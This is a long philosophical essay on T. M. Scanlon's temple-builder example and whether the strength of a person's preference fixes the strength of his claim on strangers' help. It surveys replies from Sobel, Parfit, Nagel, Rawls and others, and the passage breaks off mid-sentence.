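# Scanlon's Temple Builder: Why a Strong Preference Need Not Give an Equal Claim to Help

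## The example and the two standards of well-being it compares

Scanlon's temple builder is an example in moral philosophy about what people can ask of one another. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagines a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The man plainly cares a great deal about the monument, but Scanlon holds that his claim on strangers for help in building it is weaker than a claim for help in getting enough to eat. A *claim* here is a moral reason for other people to help someone or to give something up for that person's sake. The example bears on a more general idea, common in economics and in utilitarian ethics, that we should compare what different people stand to gain or lose by how strongly each of them wants it.

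The example is one sentence in a four-sentence passage. Scanlon begins with the general point that the strength of a stranger's claim depends on what the interest is and "need not be proportional to the importance he attaches to it". He then describes a man who would "forgo a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god". Scanlon doesn't name the man or his religion, or explain why he cannot afford both. The "temple" label came later. Quotations of the sentence differ by a couple of words, but the meaning is the same. Bruenig's *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too* has "his claim for aid in his project", where other quotations have "his claim on others for aid".

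"Preference and Urgency" appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 1975 (volume 72, number 19, pages 655 to 669) and was reprinted in 2003 as the fourth chapter of Scanlon's collection *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (Cambridge University Press, pages 70 to 83). The article came out of his work on rights. Stephen Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review essay on the collection, recounts that Scanlon had grown dissatisfied with his earlier defence of free speech, which derived the right directly from the idea of an autonomous person. Scanlon moved to the view that rights are justified by protecting important interests. He set out this view in "Rights, Goals, and Fairness", which he wrote before "Preference and Urgency" but published three years after it. This view requires a way to tell which interests are important, and "Preference and Urgency" was meant to provide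 one.

According to Scanlon's abstract, measuring well-being by preference alone gives results strongly at odds with our intuitions, and in practice we seem to use some other measure, but the reasons for doing so "seem inconclusive and possibly circular".

### Why a moral theory needs a standard of comparison

Suppose a town has money to grant only one of two requests, a new roof for one household or a piano for another. To decide on the merits, the council needs to judge, on a single scale, how much each household would gain. Scanlon begins the article by observing that arguments throughout moral philosophy depend on such a scale. We can't apply a principle of equal shares until we know what makes two shares equal. Someone who defends a right must eventually argue that people would lose more without it than others lose by respecting it.

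Utilitarians have the most obvious need for such a scale, because they judge actions and policies by the total of everyone's gains and losses. Scanlon argues that their opponents need one too. His example is John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was the leading alternative to utilitarianism at the time. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from an "Original Position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows what place they will have in that society. To choose sensibly, they must compare how well people in different places would fare. Rawls's measure is a list of "primary social goods", which Scanlon summarises in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) as income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect.

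So rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the problem. Scanlon exempts only theories that start from a system of rights and treat those rights as needing no defence. If property rights are taken as given, for instance, ownership determines who gets the food, and nobody has to weigh one person's hunger against another's wish to build a monument.

### Subjective and objective criteria

A person *prefers* one thing to another if she ranks it higher. In formal work, as Scanlon explains in his 1996 lecture, a utility function represents this ranking by assigning numbers so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. These numbers give only the order of her preferences, not their strength. *Strength of preference* is how much she would give up to get a thing, which then serves as a measure of how much the thing matters to her.

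There are ways to estimate the strength of one person's preferences. We can assign the value 1 to the builder's monument and 0 to having neither the monument nor a decent diet. If he is indifferent between a decent diet for certain and a gamble with a four-in-five chance of the monument and a one-in-five chance of neither, then on the standard theory of choice under risk the diet has the value 0.8. But the 0 and the 1 were chosen arbitrarily and for him alone, so these values don't show how his wants compare with his neighbour's. Anyone who wants to weigh different people's claims by the strength of their preferences needs some further way to put those preferences on a common scale.

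The *preference-satisfaction theory* holds that a person's life goes better the more it satisfies that person's preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more. Scanlon characterizes the broader family of "desire theories" as those that admit no standard for judging how good a person's life is apart from that person's own desires. In *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir (2003) found that legal scholars, under the influence of economics, almost universally treated "welfare" and "preference satisfaction" as synonyms. They argued about how far to trade welfare against fairness, but hardly anyone asked whether preference satisfaction was the right measure of welfare.

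In 1975, Scanlon distinguished two kinds of standard for comparing benefits and burdens. A *subjective criterion* rests solely on the preferences of the people affected. An *objective criterion* is any other standard, so it need not express a truth about the good life that would hold whatever anyone thought. A standard that gives nine tenths of the weight to people's preferences and one tenth to their nutrition is objective, because it does not rest solely on preferences. So is a list of basic needs that a society has agreed on by convention, since the list can differ from the preferences of the person whose case is being considered.

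Many theories that sound subjective fall on the objective side of this line. The economist John Harsanyi took people's informed preferences as his measure of what is good for them, but, as Scanlon notes in the lecture, he would have excluded "anti-social preferences", such as those that come from hatred of another group. Excluding them requires a moral judgment that cannot be derived from the preferences themselves. Lewinsohn-Zamir argues more generally that any plausible preference theory already contains a great deal of objectivity. That claim may be too strong for theories that only correct factual mistakes. If a man wants to drink from a glass because he does not know it holds poison, he would want something else once told, and the new preference would still arguably be his own.

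Pleasure is hard to classify. Darwall lists it with preference satisfaction as a subjective criterion. But under the definition just given, a subjective standard rests solely on people's preferences, and a standard that measures how pleasant their lives are, whether or not they most want pleasure, does not. In 1996 Scanlon grouped theories of that kind with others on which people's desires do not ultimately determine their well-being. The monument example does not depend on how pleasure is classified.

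The more important distinction is between a theory of the good life and a standard for weighing claims. Someone could believe that the builder's life goes best if he gets his monument and still deny that this determines what strangers owe him. In 1975 Scanlon wrote of "criteria of well-being" without separating the two very sharply. Darwall argues that Scanlon's real subject was always the second, the interests that give a person grounds to demand something of others. I think the text supports Darwall, because Scanlon asks what such criteria must be like to serve their purpose in moral argument.

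In the introduction to the 2003 collection, Scanlon conceded that giving an account of well-being and explaining which interests have moral weight are "less closely related" tasks than he had first supposed. He had already argued in the 1996 lecture that ideas about what we owe to one another shape the measures of well-being used in moral argument. Two people can have equal shares of the primary goods on Rawls's list even if one of them has a much happier and more successful life.

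### The three qualifications

Scanlon hedges the example in three places, and each hedge closes off a different reply.

Scanlon assumes, in a parenthesis, that the two kinds of help would demand the same sacrifice from others. Real monuments cost more than meals, so without this assumption a defender of the subjective criterion could accept his verdict and explain that helping the builder does less good for each hour or pound spent. But if each request would take forty hours of a neighbour's work and the claim to food is still stronger, a difference in sacrifice cannot be the reason.

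Scanlon also allows that the builder may be owed something. "Perhaps a person does have some claim on others", he writes, for help with a project that matters so much to him. Scanlon can accept that a neighbour with a free weekend ought to help with the stones when nobody nearby is hungry, or that the neighbour has no such duty. His argument requires only that any claim to help with the temple be weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat. A case in which we should help a devout stranger is therefore not a counterexample.

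Scanlon says the builder's claim lacks the weight of a claim to have a "truly urgent interest" met, even if the builder himself gives the two interests equal weight. That last condition is the most important part. It rules out the reply that he must secretly care more about food. It also avoids the problem of comparing different people's scales, because both interests belong to one man. However a subjective criterion compares him with his neighbours, it has to score his two interests equally because he does, whereas Scanlon gives the urgent one more weight.

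The wording shifts slightly from a *decent diet*, which the man would give up, to *enough to eat*, which is what the other claim is for. Someone might live on bread and lentils for the sake of his god and still refuse to starve for him. The man's willingness to give up a decent diet does not show how he would rank the monument against having enough to eat, so Scanlon needs to stipulate the equal weight separately.

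In *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, Elliot Porter (2024), citing page 660 of the article, takes Scanlon to call an interest urgent insofar as its effect on a person's well-being changes what support others owe. Porter adds that Scanlon uses "urgent" and "important" interchangeably. Urgency in this sense doesn't depend on deadlines, so a chronic shortage of food can be urgent, while a monument that must be finished by Friday need not be. The example raises the question of what makes an interest urgent but doesn't answer it.

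### What Scanlon does not say about the builder

Scanlon does not call the builder irrational. A person can know exactly what hunger is like and still put his god first. Scanlon's later account of well-being even lends the builder's side some support. In the 1996 lecture, he counts religious commitments among the larger goals around which people organise their lives, and he holds that success in such goals makes a life better, provided they are worth pursuing. He could consistently say that the builder's life would go worse without the monument.

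Scanlon also does not deny that the man may spend his own food money on stone for the temple. The passage is about the reasons other people have to contribute. Bruenig reads it as implying that people should not be able to buy some things, but he reaches that reading by replacing Scanlon's word "aid" with "income", a substitution that belongs to a separate dispute about cash benefits.

The example compares help with one religious project to help with food, so it also does not settle how important religion is. Freedom to worship is not part of the comparison, and someone who thinks a state should protect that freedom at great expense can accept everything Scanlon says about the monument.

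Finally, Scanlon is discussing the claim a *stranger* has on our help. The builder's brother, or other members of his congregation, may have reasons to help him that the rest of us lack. In the lecture, Scanlon considers a person who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, at some sacrifice to her own well-being, but cannot do so without help from friends or family. He thinks they may well have reason to help her, depending on their relationship to her.

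## Does the strength of a preference fix the strength of a claim?

Anyone who measures claims by strength of preference has to disagree with Scanlon about the builder or explain his verdict away. The options are easier to see if we write the dispute as four statements:

1. Equally strong preferences mean equal benefits, and a stronger preference means a larger benefit.
2. Equal benefits at equal cost to others give equal claims, and a larger benefit gives a stronger claim.
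3. The builder wants the monument at least as strongly as he wants food.
4. His claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help in getting food.

The first three statements imply that the builder's claim to help with the monument is at least as strong as a claim to food. The last denies this, so they can't all be true. Scanlon asserts that the monument gives the weaker claim, and he builds the strong preference into the example. He must therefore deny either that preferences measure benefits or that benefits measure claims, but the example alone doesn't show which. Perhaps food would do the builder more good than his preferences suggest, or perhaps the monument would do him just as much good but give strangers less reason to help.

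### A case with numbers

Suppose we can put everyone's preferences on one scale. The numbers here are invented. The builder's preference for stone scores 6, and a hungry neighbour's preference for food scores 5. Their helpers have forty hours to give, and either job would take all forty.

We can use the mixed standard from the previous section as an objective criterion, with nine tenths of the weight on preferences and one tenth on nutrition. If food scores 10 for nutrition and stone scores 0, then stone gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 overall, and food gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5.

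| Criterion | Stone | Food | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 6 | 5 | The builder |
| Nine tenths preferences, one tenth nutrition | 5.4 | 5.5 | The neighbour |
| Nutrition alone | 0 | 10 | The neighbour |

If the builder's preference scored 7, the mixed standard would give stone 6.3 and he would win again. So a criterion can be objective in Scanlon's sense and still rank helping with the monument above providing food. Scanlon claims only that food counts for more when the two interests matter equally to the person. He doesn't say how much stronger the wish for a monument would have to be to outweigh the need for food, or whether any strength would be enough.

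### Two people or one

Scanlon's passage doesn't mention a neighbour, so we can also read both claims as the builder's. Suppose he scores stone at 6 and food at 4, and the helpers will give him forty hours of help with either. Under a criterion based on his preferences, they should help him with the stone.

Giving the builder food when he asked for stone raises the problem of paternalism, because it seems to overrule a competent adult about his own life. Feeding the neighbour requires no judgment about what is good for the builder. In his 1996 lecture, Scanlon acknowledges the force of this worry in social choice theory, the formal study of how a society should base its decisions on its members' preferences. The field's usual ethical premise is that nobody should second-guess those preferences.

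Scanlon can reply that the strength of the builder's claim to help is separate from the question of what helpers may impose on him. The builder is free to refuse the food, and helpers who decline to haul stone do not stop him from hauling it himself. But on Scanlon's view, refusing the food does not give him an equally strong claim to help with the stone.

### Wanting something and benefiting from it

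The builder might want the monument very badly and gain little from it. Many philosophers who measure welfare by preferences accept that this can happen. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger whose disease everyone believes is fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. An *unrestricted* desire theory, which counts all of a person's desires, implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and turns to a *restricted* theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

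David Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, gives a moral reason for some restriction on which preferences count as self-interest: without one, people can get less because they are fair-minded. He uses an example from Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake, and Desdemona wants an even split, only because that would be fair. If we treat both wishes as measures of self-interest and split the difference, Desdemona gets a quarter. If she accepts this as the moral answer and now wants only a quarter, splitting the difference again gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing.

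Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, builds the restriction into his definition of welfare. He defines a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her self-interested preferences, weighted by their importance to her. These are preferences she has insofar as she seeks her own advantage, for things she wants for their own sake. They must also be the preferences she would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. Arneson allows that someone who devotes herself to saving the whales may end up with less welfare than a similar person who looks after herself, although neither has done anything wrong.

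The builder may be in the same position. If he wants the monument purely for his god's sake, going hungry for it sacrifices his welfare, and a preference theorist can agree that food would do him more good. To estimate how much of his preference counts toward his welfare, we could use a test that Sobel draws from the work of Mark Overvold and Thomas Carson, and ask how much more the builder cares about making the monument himself, or living to see it, than about its existing at all. If 4 of his 6 points are for its existence, only the other 2 measure his own gain, which is less than the neighbour's 5.

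The test isn't reliable, however. Suppose the builder has vowed to build the monument. Only he can keep his vow, so his whole preference passes the test, even if he regards building the monument as a duty and expects no benefit. Sobel makes this objection about promises in general. Chris Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, makes the opposite objection, that the test excludes desires that seem to count. A fan's desire for her team to win is not about her own life, yet the win still seems good for her. Heathwood reports that the problem of desires for things remote from one's own life has no generally accepted solution.

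Even a perfect test would not be enough, because the builder could have a different motive. Suppose he wants the monument as the great achievement of his own life, much as someone might want to be a successful parent. If that preference survives calm and informed reflection, Arneson's definition counts it in full, and Parfit's restricted theory counts it too. Parfit thinks such theories work best when they count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one, and this probably gives the monument more weight than any particular meal. But strangers still seem to have less reason to haul the stone than to feed someone who is hungry. The new motive makes the monument a larger benefit to the builder, but it doesn't make his request much more urgent.

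A preference theorist could say that a fully informed builder would discover that his god does not exist and lose interest in the temple. But that would make the priority of food depend on theology, and it wouldn't work for secular projects. Sobel quotes a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone wants to erect a statue of a hero he admires. The hero could be real, so full information need not remove the preference.

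Measuring benefit by something other than preferences doesn't obviously help either. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people whatever they want include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. Food is not among them, presumably because it is good mainly as a means to other things. Someone who judged lives by such a list might well think the builder's life would go better with the monument than with better meals. We need more than a different theory of the good life to explain why food comes first.

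### From benefits to claims

In the lecture, Scanlon challenges the common assumption that the same notion of well-being guides a person's own choices, determines what her friends and parents should promote for her, and measures her interests in moral argument. If that were so, whatever made the builder's life go best would also be what strangers had most reason to help him get.

Scanlon argues that people rarely think about their own well-being as such. Someone who listens to music because she enjoys it would find it strange to add that enjoyment makes for a better life. Similarly, the builder is thinking about his god. A benefactor has different reasons, because he acts for the builder's sake. Scanlon imagines that he wants to save Venice and a rich benefactor saves it "for me". He thinks this would be odd, because the reasons for saving Venice have nothing to do with him. It would make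 more sense for the benefactor to contribute to his campaign.

Scanlon says that "the concern we owe to others in general is more limited" than the concern parents owe their children. He thinks we must relieve people's pain and distress when we can do so without great sacrifice, but he doesn't think this duty comes from a broader duty to promote their well-being. If he is right, two equal benefits can give unequal claims because a duty to help covers only one of them. He admits that he may be mistaken, but adds that even if there is a general duty of benevolence, moral considerations will partly determine its content.

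His other argument concerns the stage at which we choose moral principles for people in general. How well a person's life goes depends heavily on her aims, which we don't yet know. We could adopt a principle of promoting each person's well-being, whatever it turns out to involve, and then the builder's stone would count. Or we could choose specific kinds of help that everyone has reason to want, and then food would count and the stone probably would not. Scanlon says that deciding between these approaches is already a moral choice. In 1975 he worried that this might make the argument circular. By 1996 he thought a justification could rely on other moral ideas without being circular, as long as it didn't assume the principle it was meant to support.

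In *On the Importance of Well-being* (2007), Raffaele Rodogno defends the idea that well-being matters in moral theory because it matters to the person whose well-being it is. Rodogno thinks Scanlon relies too heavily on the point that well-being consists of things, such as enjoyment, that are good in their own right, since it doesn't follow that well-being itself is unimportant to the person. Rodogno may be right, but the builder's defender needs a stronger conclusion, because well-being could be important in moral theory without equal amounts of it giving people equal claims on strangers.

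In *Well-Being from One Economist's Perspective*, a comment on the lecture, the economist Peter Hammond largely agrees with Scanlon but tries to reunite the three roles. He proposes giving each person an index of "ethical value", which represents what it would be right to do if a decision affected that person alone, and then adding up everyone's indices. Equal gains on this scale carry equal weight, but only because Hammond defines the scale that way, and he accepts that it can conflict with people's preferences. To score the builder, we would first need to know whether it was right to bring him stone or food, which is what we were trying to find out.

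### What the builder's choice reveals

The builder's choices don't put his wants on the same scale as his neighbour's, so the third statement is open to challenge. Scores of 6 for stone and 4 for food fit his choices, but so do 3 and 2. If the right scores are 3 and 2, the neighbour's 5 is higher than both, and the preference criterion gives the same verdict as Scanlon.

This is a fair point about the evidence, but it does little to defend the preference criterion. Arneson notes that equality of welfare presupposes numerical comparisons between people. The preference criterion presupposes them too. If there is a common scale, we can suppose that the builder's preference scores 6 on it. If there isn't, the criterion cannot rank the two claims at all. When both claims are the builder's own, the scale makes no difference, since 3 against 2 favours stone just as 6 against 4 does.

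A better objection is that the builder's choice shows only what he wants beforehand. Parfit argues that we should compare two possible lives by looking at the preferences the person would have in each. After six months of bad meals, some real builders would surely want food far more than they had expected. But we can suppose that this one would want the monument just as much in every hungry month, and that on a good diet he would miss it badly.

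### Letting people direct their own share of concern

Sobel agrees with Scanlon that well-being is the wrong measure of what morality should promote for people. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel think it includes too much, but Sobel thinks it can also include too little, because people care about many things besides their own welfare. He proposes an "autonomy principle", under which each person, if well informed and aware of how others will combine her wishes with everyone else's, decides which of her concerns should receive the moral weight due to her. Desdemona could put forward her wish for cake and leave fairness to the procedure for combining wishes. Someone else could put the rain forest ahead of her career.

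He compares a theorist who counts only welfare with a waiter. A customer orders salad, and the waiter asks what she would want if she ignored her health. She says ice cream, so he brings ice cream and insists that he has followed her wishes. The theorist treats the builder in much the same way when he ignores the builder's devotion because it isn't self-interested.

Suppose the builder's neighbours owe him forty hours of help because he is hungry. If he may direct those hours as he likes, he can ask for help with his temple's stone, and his claim to that help will be as strong as his claim to food would have been, which contradicts Scanlon's verdict.

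The conflict is narrower than it looks, because Sobel's principle covers how to use a person's share of concern, not how large that share should be. He calls a version that let people set their own weight "obviously false". His principle therefore avoids the worry that people with expensive tastes would take more than their fair share, and it gives the builder no advantage over a hungry neighbour just because the builder wants stone more than the neighbour wants food.

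When both claims are the builder's own, Scanlon can reply that the neighbours owe the forty hours because the man is hungry, and that stone for his temple would not relieve his hunger. If I offer to drive an injured stranger to hospital and he asks for a lift to the races instead, I may agree, but my reason for offering the first trip is not a reason to make the second. Sobel's view is more convincing when a person already has a fair share of resources that is hers to use. The disagreement is over whether help from strangers is a share of this kind or a response to a particular need.

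Sobel also sees a problem for his own principle in another of Sen's examples. An idealist is willing to sacrifice his well-being completely for a cause, but this doesn't make it acceptable for everyone else to ignore what happens to him. Sobel suggests that perhaps we always owe people help with their basic needs, and that the autonomy principle governs what we owe beyond that. This view would bring him much closer to Scanlon, because the builder's hunger would then give strangers a reason to feed him, no matter what he asked for.

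Consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they do, would find it harder to make basic needs their whole standard, because they usually hold that a person should weigh her own interests just as others should. Sobel points out that someone alone on a desert island would then have to meet her basic needs even when other things mattered more to her. A castaway builder would be wrong to skip meals for his monument. Scanlon avoids this result because he is describing claims on other people, so the castaway can still put his god first.

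### Is priority for food just a useful rule?

A utilitarian can accept that the builder's claim is as strong as his preference and still tell helpers to feed people first. Helpers can usually see that someone is hungry, but they can't easily tell how much someone wants a monument, and anyone who wants help has a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose ten people ask for help with monuments and each insists that his preference scores 6. One is telling the truth, and the other nine have preferences that score 2. If helpers can't tell them apart, hauling stone for one of them will satisfy a preference worth (6 + 9 × 2) ÷ 10 = 2.4 points on average, while feeding someone like the neighbour will satisfy one worth 5. The rule does better overall, even though it gives the wrong answer for the sincere builder.

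People already use rough measures in this way. Hammond mentions life expectancy, infant mortality and literacy, which measure well-being imperfectly but can suggest where foreign aid should go. He also describes software that cost $25 or the price of twenty loaves of bread in the buyer's country, whichever was less. Arneson observes that laws roughly favour preferences that are widespread and hard to change. American law, for example, caters to people's aversion to public nudity but not to their aversion to badly dressed passers-by. A utilitarian could defend putting food before monuments on similar grounds.

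Scanlon answers that the example leaves out the uncertainty. We know how much the builder wants the monument, and a decent diet is a lot to sacrifice just to fake that desire. If doubt about his sincerity were the only reason to feed the neighbour first, helpers who did so and then learned that the builder really did score 6 should think they had made an unlucky mistake, but it seems doubtful that many of them would.

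The utilitarian can say that we formed our intuitions in ordinary life, where sincerity is hard to check, and that they persist even when a philosopher tells us to assume it. One example can't rule this out. But on this view the builder's claim is not weaker, and we only mistakenly think it is. If someone invented a reliable test of how much people want things, a utilitarian who held this view would have to help a builder with a high enough score before the hungry.

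## What makes one interest more urgent than another

If the builder's claim to stone is weaker than a claim to food, something other than the strength of his preferences must make it weaker. Urgency is meant to do this, but Scanlon himself worries that the reasons for using an objective criterion are inconclusive and may be circular.

It is circular to argue that strangers should feed the neighbour before they haul stone because the interest in food is more urgent, if "urgent" just means "gives a strong claim". The argument would then give someone who doubted the verdict no reason to accept it. Darwall reads the 1975 article in roughly this way, taking an urgent interest to be one that warrants a weighty claim. To avoid the circle, we need a feature of interests that we can recognise before we know what claims they give.

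Urgency in Scanlon's sense doesn't depend on time, although hungry people often can't wait and monuments usually can. Porter thinks it therefore misses something. A nurse always has reason to keep oxygen flowing to a patient's brain, but the reason becomes more urgent with every minute that the blood has stopped. In Porter's retelling of *Hamlet*, the prince is right to overthrow an ineffective king but broods for so long that many more people die in an invasion. He does the right thing and still deserves criticism for how he does it. Porter concludes that urgent considerations require us to stop deliberating and commit ourselves. This helps explain when to act, but it can't explain Scanlon's ranking, because the claim to food would still seem stronger if the food and the stone could both wait until next month.

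Rawls reports in *Social unity and primary goods* (1982) that Scanlon, near the end of his article, distinguishes a naturalist interpretation of urgency from a conventionalist one. The naturalist interpretation bases urgency on facts about human life and functioning, while the conventionalist one bases it on what people with different aims can agree to treat as important.

### Facts about human functioning

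The philosopher Norman Daniels's account of health needs is close to the naturalist one. He holds that health needs are whatever people require to maintain normal functioning for our species, and that these needs matter because disease and disability narrow the range of lives open to a person. On this view, a deaf man's claim to a hearing aid depends on his hearing loss and what it prevents him from doing, so he doesn't have to show how badly he wants to hear.

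We can extend this to food, because the body stops working without it. A doctor can diagnose starvation without knowing what anyone owes the patient. We can't extend it to a monument, because nobody needs one to function normally.

Wisniewski (2011), in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, says that on the naturalist view urgency "consists in the duty to preserve the life and life functions" of agents. As worded, this is circular again, because urgency was supposed to explain the duty to help. But his rationale suggests a better version. People have to be alive and reasonably healthy to form any desires or act on them. If that fact makes food urgent, the duty can follow from that urgency.

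Wisniewski's main objection concerns the definition of health. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, defines health as normal functioning, where each part of the body makes its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction. What is typical depends on which people we compare, and Boorse compares people of the same age, sex and race. If we compared heavy drinkers only with one another, a drinker's damaged liver would be typical and so count as healthy. Wisniewski draws on Elselijn Kingma's argument that no natural fact makes Boorse's groups the right ones. Occurring naturally doesn't set them apart, since diabetes occurs naturally too, and natural selection can preserve harmful traits such as sickle-cell anaemia. If the choice of groups depends on social judgments about what counts as a disease, he concludes, a naturalistic account of urgency appears unfeasible.

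This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a value-free line between health and disease, but the naturalist can rank food above a monument without such a line. Starvation kills people whichever group we compare them with. The naturalist can admit that social judgment helps settle borderline cases and still rely on the clear ones.

A more worrying problem is that the urgency of a claim does not always depend on how well a person functions. An infertile man who has never wanted children falls short of Boorse's standard, but he hardly has an urgent claim to treatment. An infertile man who longs for a child might have one, though he differs from the first man only in his preference. Conversely, a headache may not harm survival or reproduction, but there is still reason to relieve it.

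If food matters because it lets the builder pursue his aims, he can reply that he manages to build while living on bread and lentils, and that stone would do more for his aims than better meals would. Facts about his body don't explain why strangers should give priority to the help that does less for those aims.

### What people with different aims could accept

The conventionalist tries to explain urgency through the builder's relations with other people. In a passage that Rawls quotes, Scanlon describes urgency on this view as "a construct put together for the purposes of moral argument". The construct is useful because it gives people with different preferences a standard of justification they can all accept. Suppose the builder wants stone, one neighbour wants a piano and another a telescope. None can expect the others to share these aims. But they all need to eat, and each can see why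 the others do, so they could agree to give food a great deal of weight.

Wisniewski objects that if everyone agreed, the urgent interest would be whatever everyone wanted most, so the criterion would practically coincide with a subjective one. But people can agree on a standard without having the same preferences, as fans of opposing teams can agree on the offside rule. The builder could accept that strangers should give priority to food and still want his monument more than food.

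As Wisniewski says, societies don't reach unanimous agreements in practice. If a majority imposes its standard, a dissenter may have reason to go along for fear of punishment, but the vote alone gives him no other reason. Wisniewski thinks that relying instead on what reasonable and well-informed people would accept abandons the conventional approach, because reason and knowledge don't belong to any particular society.

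The conventionalist can accept this and give up little more than the name. The standard Scanlon describes has to be mutually *acceptable*, but nobody needs to have voted for it. Local conventions could still settle details, such as what counts as a decent diet. Rawls says his own account resembles Scanlon's conventionalist description, but he would not want to call it a convention either.

Wisniewski also points out that people belong to several groups with incompatible conventions. Someone who is both devout and patriotic has to decide whether his god or his country comes first in his own life. But strangers can decide what help they owe him without settling that question. Wisniewski's objection is stronger when the strangers come from societies with different ideas of a decent minimum, because then it is unclear whose standard should apply.

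Wisniewski calls his worries about the two approaches inconclusive, then defends autonomy and people's ownership of their own bodies and minds as objective values. On his view, these rights rule out aggression. But neighbours who decline to haul stone or share food aren't attacking anyone, so we can't use these rights to decide which request should come first.

The conventionalist still has to explain why people should agree to give food priority. If the reason is that food is more urgent, the explanation is circular again.

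### The headache and the would-be pianist

Nagel (1979) offers a possible answer in *The Limits of Objectivity*. An *agent-neutral reason* is one that anyone has, whatever their aims. An *agent-relative reason* is one that a person has because of his own aims, commitments or position. If Nagel has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise that may be just as strong as his reason to want the headache to go away. But other people have little or no reason to care whether he succeeds.

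The severity of pain affects what other people should do. If you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, Nagel thinks you should give it to the stranger if his pain is much worse than yours. A strong wish to play all of Beethoven's piano sonatas by heart doesn't by itself give someone the same claim to help.

Nagel explains the difference by whether other people must share someone's values to have a reason to help him. They can recognise that a headache is bad without sharing any of the sufferer's values. They can also understand why an aspiring pianist practises, but that doesn't give them a reason to promote his playing unless they share his ambition. Nagel therefore denies that satisfying preferences has any general agent-neutral value. The strength of a preference generally affects what its owner has reason to do, but it doesn't determine how much reason everyone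 else has to help. If he is right, the builder can have an excellent reason to haul stone all day while his neighbours have very little reason to join him.

Other people may have some reason to help the pianist, because frustrated people are unhappy and unhappiness matters agent-neutrally. Nagel thinks this reason is rather weak, since the pianist's goal is to play well, not to feel pleased. This fits Scanlon's concession that the builder may have some claim to help.

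Nagel makes an exception for liberty and opportunity. People have agent-neutral reasons to care whether others have the freedom and the general means to lead their own lives, just as they do to care about others' health, food and physical comfort. Strangers can therefore have good reason to protect the builder's freedom to pursue his project without having a comparable reason to complete it for him.

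#### A believer who did not choose his faith

Nagel suggests, as an admittedly rough rule, that involuntary desires give rise to agent-neutral values and adopted desires to agent-relative ones. Suppose the builder grew up in his faith, has never been able to doubt it and feels commanded to build. His desire for the monument seems about as involuntary as a desire to be rid of a headache. Under this rule, strangers would have a strong reason to help with the temple, contrary to Scanlon's verdict.

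Nagel's underlying explanation handles this case better than his rule does. Strangers who don't share the builder's faith can see that a headache is bad, but they can't see the value he sees in the monument, however he came by that faith. His claim to their help depends on whether they would have to adopt his values, which he may not have chosen.

If the builder is terrified of his god's anger, strangers have an agent-neutral reason to relieve his terror. If only the finished monument would do that, they have a reason to help with the stone after all. The builder may also reject the comparison with the pianist. The pianist can admit that it doesn't matter impersonally whether he ever plays the sonatas, but the builder thinks his god really deserves the monument and that everyone has reason to help build it. Nagel's account therefore gives Scanlon's verdict only if strangers may reject this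 belief or set it aside when they decide what they owe him.

### Shared general interests

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, gives an answer that doesn't require strangers to judge whether the builder's religion is true. He was replying to the economist John Roemer, whose theorem was meant to show that anyone who wants to equalise resources must end up equalising welfare. Roemer's framework recorded how much utility people got from bundles of goods but left out the "names" of the goods, so it couldn't distinguish food from stone if they had the same effects on utility. Roemer concluded that a theory of justice must take account of these names. Scanlon agreed, and asked how a list of names could be fair to people with different preferences.

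People who want different things might still all want their preferences satisfied, but treating that as their common interest would lead back to utility. Scanlon instead looked for common elements in what they want, such as food, shelter and education. He called these *shared general interests*, and he thought a list of resources was fair if it adequately measured people's ability to advance them.

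Education shows why Scanlon didn't treat these interests as mere parts of a larger interest in utility. Education changes what people want, so a school could perhaps raise its pupils' utility by training them to want only cheap things. But people don't generally think that greater satisfaction is always a reason to change their preferences. According to Scanlon, they want preferences that withstand reflection and knowledge of the facts.

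Scanlon's list also includes an interest in pursuing one's religious convictions. People of different faiths can recognise this interest, and it supports protection against discrimination, opportunities for religious observance and freedom to distribute religious literature. Once people have a fair share of these, Scanlon thinks, a resource-based theory of justice requires nothing more for religion. So the builder has a claim to worship freely, but his devotion doesn't entitle him to extra stone for his temple.

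The builder could object that this depends on how we describe his interest. Few people share an interest in "a monument to my god", but many share an interest in "a place to worship". We could make food look equally peculiar by calling it "rye bread with caraway seeds".

Scanlon accepts that the list isn't simply given. Someone who wants to change it has to point to more specific interests and argue that the current measure neglects them, so the argument relies on names "all the way down". He adds that "preference" is itself a "name", and not a particularly potent one. Strangers learn little about the builder's interest if he says only that he would strongly prefer stone, but they can see what kind of interest is at stake if he says that people of his faith have nowhere to pray while everyone else has a chapel. That might be a good claim, but a plain hall would meet it, however much more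 he wanted a monument.

An interest can be widely shared without being urgent, however. Almost everyone enjoys entertainment, but a request for concert tickets shouldn't compete with a request for food. A list of shared interests limits what people can appeal to, but we still need a way to rank those interests.

### The needs of citizens

Rawls chooses the items for his own list by asking what people need in a particular role. We choose a friend's birthday present by thinking about what she would like, but her doctor is expected to consider what would restore her health. For questions of justice, Rawls asks what people need as free and equal citizens who form their own aims and cooperate with others over a complete life. These needs are "objective in a way that desires are not", because a citizen can be wrong about whether she needs something for that role.

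He contrasts this with a utilitarian comparison, which he writes as

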